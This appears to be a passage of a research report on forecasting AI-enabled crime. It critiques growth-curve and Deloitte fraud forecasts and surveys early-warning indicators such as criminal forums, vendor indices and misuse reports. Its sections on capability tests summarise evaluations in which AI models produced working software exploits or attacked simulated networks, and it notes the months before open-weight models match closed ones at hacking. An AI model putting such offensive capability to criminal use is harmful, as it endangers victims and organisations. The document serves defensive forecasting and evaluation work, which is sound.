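Better early data would not necessarily show where growth will level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even perfect data from before that point would fit many different ceilings equally well. With the ordinary logistic curve, the ceiling can be calculated in principle, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that data from only the early and middle stages leave an extremely wide range of possible values.

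People who fit an S-curve to early data tend to predict that growth will stop sooner than it does. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a final total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

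The first people to adopt a technology may differ from later adopters, so early data may contain no information about the majority. This is a serious problem for forecasting AI crime. If the first offenders to use AI agents are skilled hackers, their numbers are little help in predicting how many beginners will follow.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is safer to estimate from other data, such as the number of possible victims or of bank accounts that can receive the money, than from the curve itself. The curve also assumes that a crime levels off and stays there, but Symantec's count of covert cryptocurrency mining attempts halved within a year of its peak.

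### Deloitte's $40 billion

The best-known dollar forecast in this field comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Deloitte gave the growth rate as 32 percent a year, which would lead to $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take 34 percent, but the difference may be only rounding.

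The starting figure is more of a problem. Deloitte used the 26 categories in the FBI's complaint data, which add up to $12.35 billion in reported losses for 2023. They include ransomware, stalking and threats of violence, which are not fraud, and they cover crimes that don't involve AI. So the $40 billion is a forecast of nearly everything Americans will report losing to internet crime, though it is easily mistaken for the cost of AI fraud.

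| Year | Deloitte's base growing 32% a year | Losses the FBI recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | not yet published |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | not yet published |

The forecast has done well so far, but this is weak evidence for Deloitte's reasoning about AI. Recorded losses had already grown by about 31 percent a year from 2015 to 2020. Extending that trend from 2023 without considering AI gives $36 billion for 2027. Victims linked only 4 percent of the 2025 losses to AI, though many may not have noticed that AI was used.

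Deloitte's staff scored each category's exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. These rates are expert judgements, and at least one looks far too high. In the aggressive scenario, losses from email fraud reach $11.5 billion by 2027. Recorded losses from business email compromise were $2.9 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so losses would have to almost quadruple in two years.

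The result depends heavily on how fraud losses are defined. After adjusting for under-reporting, the Federal Trade Commission estimated that Americans lost $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023 (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), about 13 times Deloitte's starting figure and four times its forecast for 2027.

Deloitte has also forecast losses from frauds in which victims send the money themselves. Using data from the Federal Trade Commission instead of the FBI, it predicts a rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16 percent a year. That is half the rate of the first forecast, but both could turn out to be right because they cover different crimes.

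### Starting from similar crimes

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster collects similar crimes from the past, looks at how they grew, and uses the typical result as a first estimate for the new crime. The forecaster then adjusts this estimate only for a specific reason. Planners use the same method to correct optimistic budgets for railways and bridges.

Business email compromise is a good case to include in the reference class for AI fraud because its losses have been recorded for many years. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk on trends in cybercrime, gives losses of $226 million for 2014 and $1.3 billion for 2018, which is growth of 55 percent a year. Extending this trend would have given a forecast of about $28 billion for 2025, nine times what the FBI recorded. Losses grew by an average of 13 percent a year after 2018, and have grown by less than 2 percent a year since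 2023.

Growth also slowed for the other online crimes with usable figures. Phishing complaints rose twelvefold from 2018 to 2021 and have since fallen by about 40 percent. Ransomware complaints in 2025 were less than three times the number in 2014. None of these yearly counts doubled every year for more than three years in a row.

NCMEC's AI-related reports have already more than doubled two years running. If they follow the same pattern, they will no longer double every year by about 2027. Even if they double in both 2026 and 2027, the total will be 1.6 million, not 34 million.

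The method's weak point is the choice of past crimes to compare against. Only a few have usable figures, and none of those failed to catch on. Most of them also depended on collecting money, which someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't need to do. Password theft on AOL in 1995 may be a closer match, because the stolen account was itself the reward, but no official statistics cover it.

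### Did earlier technology make cybercrime more expensive?

The widest reference class is cybercrime as a whole. In 2012, Anderson, Barton and colleagues published *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which they believed to be the first systematic study of that cost. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for it after another report put the cost to the country at £27 billion a year, a figure experts widely disbelieved.

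"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" estimated the direct cost of cybercrime to a typical citizen. Traditional offences that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost the low hundreds of pounds, euros or dollars a year. Frauds that the internet had substantially changed, such as card fraud, cost a few pounds, euros or dollars. Crimes that existed only because of the internet cost tens of pence or cents.

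Seven years later, most of the same researchers repeated the study as *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. They found the overall picture unchanged, even though smartphones had replaced PCs as most people's main device and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of payments, because people were paying for much more online and by card. But particular crimes had changed a lot. Clayton, who worked on both studies, noted that antivirus fraud had almost disappeared while technical support scams were growing very fast.

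These estimates are only orders of magnitude, however, so they can hide large changes. The middle group cost "a few" pounds or dollars in the 2012 paper and "tens" in the 2019 one, which could be a severalfold rise. Losses reported to the FBI rose from about $13 per American in 2020 to about $60 in 2025. Both figures are in the tens, although the second is nearly five times the first. The two studies are good evidence against a forecast of hundredfold growth but hardly any evidence against fivefold growth.

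AI could plausibly break the pattern. Smartphones and cloud services gave criminals new places to find victims, but people still had to write the messages and do most of the talking. AI can take over much of this work, and Deloitte argues that it lets fraudsters target many victims at once with the same or fewer resources. Fraud could then grow much faster than payments, which it did not do between 2012 and 2019.

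AI may not make fraud grow faster, because criminals still need accounts to receive the money and banks also use AI to detect fraud. American fraud losses do not yet clearly break from their earlier trend. A rise in fraud as a share of payments over several years would be better evidence of such a break than a rise in total losses, because total losses also grow when people pay for more things online.

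AI could also make crime cost society more without raising victims' losses. Anderson and colleagues found that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention was probably more than $1 billion. If AI scams force every bank and phone company to buy new defences, a forecast of victims' losses will leave out most of the cost.

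### A forecast that can be scored

In the 2019 talk, Clayton predicted that "BEC [business email compromise] will fall once the accountants regain the upper hand". Recorded losses have more than doubled since then, but that doesn't show the prediction was wrong, because it gives no date beyond "medium term" and the accountants may not have regained the upper hand yet.

A forecast needs a defined offence, a data source, a date and a probability to be scored. Clayton could have given a 60 percent chance that the FBI's report for 2024 would show lower losses from business email compromise than the $1.3 billion of 2018. The FBI recorded $2.8 billion, so this forecast would have a Brier score of 0.6², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

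Deloitte's forecast can be rewritten in the same way. Losses would have to grow 1.92-fold between 2025 and 2027 to reach $40 billion. The FBI's totals since 2020 cover four overlapping two-year periods, in which losses grew 2.45-fold, 1.81-fold, 1.61-fold and 1.67-fold. Only the first was fast enough, and it began during the pandemic. One in four would be a fair starting estimate, and the slower growth since then is a reason to go lower. A forecast that anyone could check in 2028 is therefore:

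*There is a 15 percent chance that the FBI's annual report for 2027 will put total reported losses from internet crime at $40 billion or more.*

The data source should be public. Clayton complained that much research on cybercrime relies on company data that researchers may not share, so nobody else can check the conclusions. The forecaster should also state in advance what happens to the forecast if the source changes how it counts crimes. For example, in its report for 2025, the FBI counted charity fraud separately, after not doing so in the two previous years, and turned crimes against children from a crime type into a label.

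A forecast of AI-related losses needs a rule for what happens if the FBI changes its definition. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related. If it starts to require evidence that the offender used AI, the recorded losses could fall while the crime is still growing. The simplest rule is to cancel the forecast if the definition changes before the forecast's end date.

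## Which signs give early warning of a new type of crime?

Forecasters can fit a growth curve only to a crime that already has a few years of counts. Before that, they need leading indicators, which are measurable signs that tend to change before a crime becomes common. The lead time ranges from months to decades, and most indicators also change at times when no new crime follows.

### What horizon scanners look for

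Horizon scanning assumes that change rarely comes without warning. According to Hammocks and colleagues, weak signals usually appear in fringe or scientific publications before they reach mainstream sources. For example, a 1996 paper properly described ransomware 18 years before the FBI counted 1,402 complaints about it in a year.

Hammocks and colleagues distinguish crimes that have begun from opportunities that nobody has used yet. Crimes that have begun leave traces in police records, so analysing those records is the right method for the near future. Finding unused opportunities, which leave no such traces, requires reading specialist literature, questioning experts or organising red-teaming, in which people play the part of offenders.

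### Changes of method in police reports

Software that extracted the method of each crime from police reports would let analysts see a new method while it was still rare. The difficulty is that rare things also fluctuate by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software sorts a force's fraud reports into 500 methods, each of which normally appears twice a month. If reports arrive independently, a given method will reach six or more in about 1.7 percent of months by luck alone. With 500 methods, that produces

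500 × 0.0166 ≈ 8 false alarms a month

An analyst could raise the threshold to nine reports, which cuts false alarms to about one every eight months but misses a method that is growing slowly. It works nearly as well to keep the threshold at six and wait for a second month:

500 × 0.0166² ≈ 0.14 a month, or one every seven months

So the rule that novelty matters only if it lasts can be applied quite cheaply, at the price of a month's delay.

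Language models can now read free text well enough to make such a system plausible, but somebody would have to check their sorting against a random sample, as researchers did in the 2026 forum study. The method also gives warning earlier than official statistics, but only after victims have noticed an offence and reported it, which most never do.

### Talk on criminal forums

Offenders discuss methods before victims can report them, so forum talk should give an earlier warning. Group-IB, a security company based in Singapore, found that forum posts with AI keywords had risen by 371 percent since 2019. Replies to these posts peaked at more than 300,000 in 2023 and numbered 298,231 in 2025. Group-IB concludes that AI is now core infrastructure for criminals, but the reply counts suggest a burst of interest after ChatGPT that never grew further, and the forum study found only modest use of AI.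 Because AI was widely discussed everywhere in 2023, a better indicator would compare the growth of AI talk on criminal forums with its growth on ordinary ones.

Where the talk takes place also matters. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the "market for lemons", an old problem in economics. A buyer cannot judge a hacking tool before paying, because a seller who explains how it works has given it away. Sellers of worthless tools can therefore undercut sellers of good ones and drive them out. On a forum where this has happened, most activity is would-be criminals cheating each other.

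To find out which forums escape this, Campobasso and colleagues searched 23 of them for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals. They counted a forum as successful if someone arrested for selling criminal goods or services had traded there. The administrators of successful forums tended to stay out of the trading, verify sellers and have a financial reason to keep the market working.

A forecaster could use this to give more weight to a few posts on a well-run forum than to thousands on a badly run one. But arrests also depend on where the police look, and Campobasso and colleagues accept that a forum without a known arrest may still support real trade.

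An analyst who watches only cybercrime forums could mistake a move to other platforms for a fall in crime. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that forum activity has declined and that there is evidence of users moving to chat channels, where messages are more likely to disappear. The centre now also collects messages from 1,521 of these channels.

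### Prices and availability of criminal services

The release of a ready-made tool has been one of the better signs in the past. AOHell came out months before phishing took off, and Coinhive came out months before covert cryptocurrency mining took off.

Advertisements can be a misleading sign because sellers also advertise things that don't work, such as the "Dark AI" chatbots that disappointed forum members. Group-IB found at least three vendors renting out criminal chatbots for $30 to $200 a month, with more than 1,000 users in all. That comes to roughly $30,000 to $200,000 a month, which is small by the standards of online crime. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, mentions a vendor who charges about $3,000 a year for a face-swapping package. That price may be better evidence of a working product, since buyers find out right away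 if a deepfake fails an identity check.

A falling price can mean that a service has become easier to supply, but it can also mean that the product has lost value. The price of the cards stolen from Target halved because banks were cancelling them. Repeat purchases would be more informative than price, though outsiders can seldom see them.

### Tests of what AI models can do

Researchers can also test whether AI can help with a crime before any offender tries it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for fraud, impersonation and other crimes. It also has experts act as criminals to find uses that its testers had not thought of. It plans to test consumer apps built on the models too, such as those that edit images. This is sensible, because the clearest warning about fake sexual images was an app, DeepNude, in 2019.

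However, criminals do not necessarily use every ability an AI model has. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that attackers want easy money and do extra work only when forced to. In September 2026, Sanabria had seen little evidence that criminals were routinely using AI to create attacks on unknown software flaws, and guessed that they were still earning enough from flaws several years old. If so, a test could correctly show that a model can create such attacks but still be a false alarm about crime until defenders fix the old flaws.

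Tests are more useful if they report costs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A forecaster can use that figure to calculate how much a criminal would need to earn from an attack to break even.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. This was six months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That gap does not show how far ahead a capability test can warn of a new crime. A disclosed flaw is not a crime, and some of the flaws came to light because defenders were looking harder.

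### How long until anyone can download it?

AI companies' safeguards matter less once a model of equal ability is free to download. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding the earliest closed model that scores about as well as the best open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

Open-weight AI models were 6-7 months behind closed models at hacking in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

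AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would occupy an expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so GLM-5.2 would probably do worse against a real company.

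The delay is shorter for general ability than for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December. Someone who used that figure for hacking would expect the danger about three months too early. Individual models also vary. The American standards agency NIST found that the open model Kimi K3 never took control of its target in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

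This indicator has already passed one rough test. Adding six to seven months to the April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview would have predicted a comparable open-weight model in October or November. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

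But offenders do not have to wait for a downloadable model, since extortionists have already used Anthropic's closed models. The delay before downloadable models gain an ability is therefore best used to estimate the latest date by which offenders will have that ability without supervision. They may use it sooner, or have no use for it.

### New targets, company reports and first prosecutions

Forecasters can measure the adoption of a new product years before anyone abuses it. For AI agents with payment access, the useful numbers are how many can pay without asking their owner and how much each may spend. Sales figures alone would be misleading, since a million agents that need approval for every payment give a thief little opportunity. The same approach works for new ways to collect money, such as bitcoin in the years before the CryptoLocker ransomware.

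AI companies' misuse reports are the only indicator that describes what offenders asked a model to do. Anthropic's report on the hacker who extorted 17 organisations came out eleven months before the security company Sysdig disclosed, in July 2026, what it called the first fully agentic ransomware. That much warning is useful, but this is only one example, and the crime is still not common. The reports also leave out offenders who run open-weight models on their own computers.

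The first prosecution for a new type of crime usually comes too late to give early warning. By the time an English court jailed Hugh Nelson in October 2024, reports of AI-made abuse images already numbered tens of thousands a year. A prosecution is strong evidence that a crime is real, which is why Campobasso and colleagues used arrests to judge forums, but it is little help in predicting whether others will follow.

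### What goes into a vendor's index

Some companies combine several signs into one number. TRM Labs' index of AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams scored highest, followed by hacking and ransomware, with the drug trade last.

TRM Labs gives each type of crime a weighted score for the prevalence, breadth and sophistication of its AI use. Prevalence is the share of known activity that involves AI. Breadth is the number of stages, from choosing victims to cashing out, at which criminals use AI. Sophistication ranges from simple AI-written text to autonomous systems. Where the company cannot measure these, its experts estimate them. Its description of the method doesn't give the weights.

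An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose all three count equally, and a crime scores 5 for prevalence and 80 each for breadth and sophistication. Its index is

(5 + 80 + 80) ÷ 3 = 55

AI might then be involved in only one case in twenty. If that share doubled, the index would rise by less than two points, to 57, but a single spectacular case could raise it more. The ransomware that Sysdig found would count towards sophistication, although TRM Labs itself says the victim had no reliable way to pay.

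TRM Labs scores each year only on evidence published by then. This guards against hindsight, but the index can rise just because more people are writing about AI crime. Similarly, *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* attributes part of the 2025 record of $158 billion in illicit flows to better tracing, which added older, previously unidentified activity to the count. Outsiders have seldom checked such data. According to Thomson Reuters, TRM's competitor Chainalysis is one of the few firms whose data has been examined in a peer-reviewed study, and that study used a tiny sample.

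One component of the index is more useful than the total. Mentions of AI in scam reports have risen about 25-fold since 2022, but TRM Labs found that only about half of the increase came from scams that used AI or sold fake AI products. The rest came from reports in which victims had used a chatbot to look into the scam. The FBI's AI category would be more useful if it were split the same way.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, introduces a Cyber Weapon Index that ranks AI models by their hacking ability. The index gives the same false alarms as other capability tests. Booz Allen concludes that America must spend quickly on AI-based defence, which would also benefit the firm's own large defence business.

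### Would these signs have caught ransomware?

Nobody tracked most of these indicators before 2013, so testing them against ransomware means reconstructing their earlier values. The test also needs a comparison with a crime that was possible but never became common, such as electronic pickpocketing. In the 2000s, security researchers showed that a hidden reader could pick up data from a contactless bank card in somebody's pocket. Shops sold shielded wallets, and hundreds of millions of people came to carry the cards, but this kind of theft has stayed very rare.

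| Indicator | How far ahead it runs | Typical false alarm | Ransomware before 2013 | Electronic pickpocketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New methods in police reports | Months ahead of official statistics | Chance clusters | Weak signal from about 2005 | No alarm |
| Forum talk | Months to years | Publicity, as in 2023 | Unknown, though archives go back to 2002 | Unknown |
| Criminal services for sale | Months | Products that do not work | Partial, since infected computers were for sale | Probably no alarm |
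| Capability tests | Months to decades | Abilities that offenders do not need | Alarm in 1996, 17 years early | False alarm |
| Open-weight delay | 4 to 7 months for hacking | Access without use | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Adoption of a new target | Years | Targets that are hard to profit from | Alarm in the 1990s, as homes got computers | False alarm |
| New way to collect money | Years | Also favours crimes that fail for other reasons | Alarm from 2009 | No alarm |
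| Company misuse reports | About a year, from one example | Striking but untypical cases | Alarm from about 2005, by antivirus firms | No alarm |
| First prosecution | Usually none | One-off offenders | Alarm in 1990, after the first disk | No alarm |
| Vendor indices | Unknown | Publicity and better detection | None existed | None existed |

Several indicators would have flagged ransomware, but most would have done so too early for a police force to keep taking the warnings seriously. The capability test and the spread of a new target would also have raised a false alarm about electronic pickpocketing. Pickpockets had no safe way to take the money, because a card payment needs a merchant account, which can be traced to its owner. An analyst who waited for both a working method and a new way to collect money would have warned of ransomware in 2009, four years early, and would not have warned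 of electronic pickpocketing.

Combining indicators generally makes warnings more reliable. For illustration, suppose 50 of 1,000 new criminal methods will become common, and an indicator flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. It raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only 17 percent are right. If an analyst waits until two independent indicators of this kind agree, there are 32 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so 46 percent are right. However, the analyst then misses 18 of the methods that become common, instead of 10.

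The calculation assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent. Forum talk, vendors' indices and victims' mentions of AI all rise when AI is in the news, so warnings from all three may be little better evidence than a warning from one. A capability test and a count of accounts for receiving stolen money share far fewer causes of error.

The rule about collecting money comes from hindsight, and it fits some crimes badly. Criminals had a way to collect money from business email compromise years before the crime spread, and an analyst who required a payment method would have missed fake nudes.
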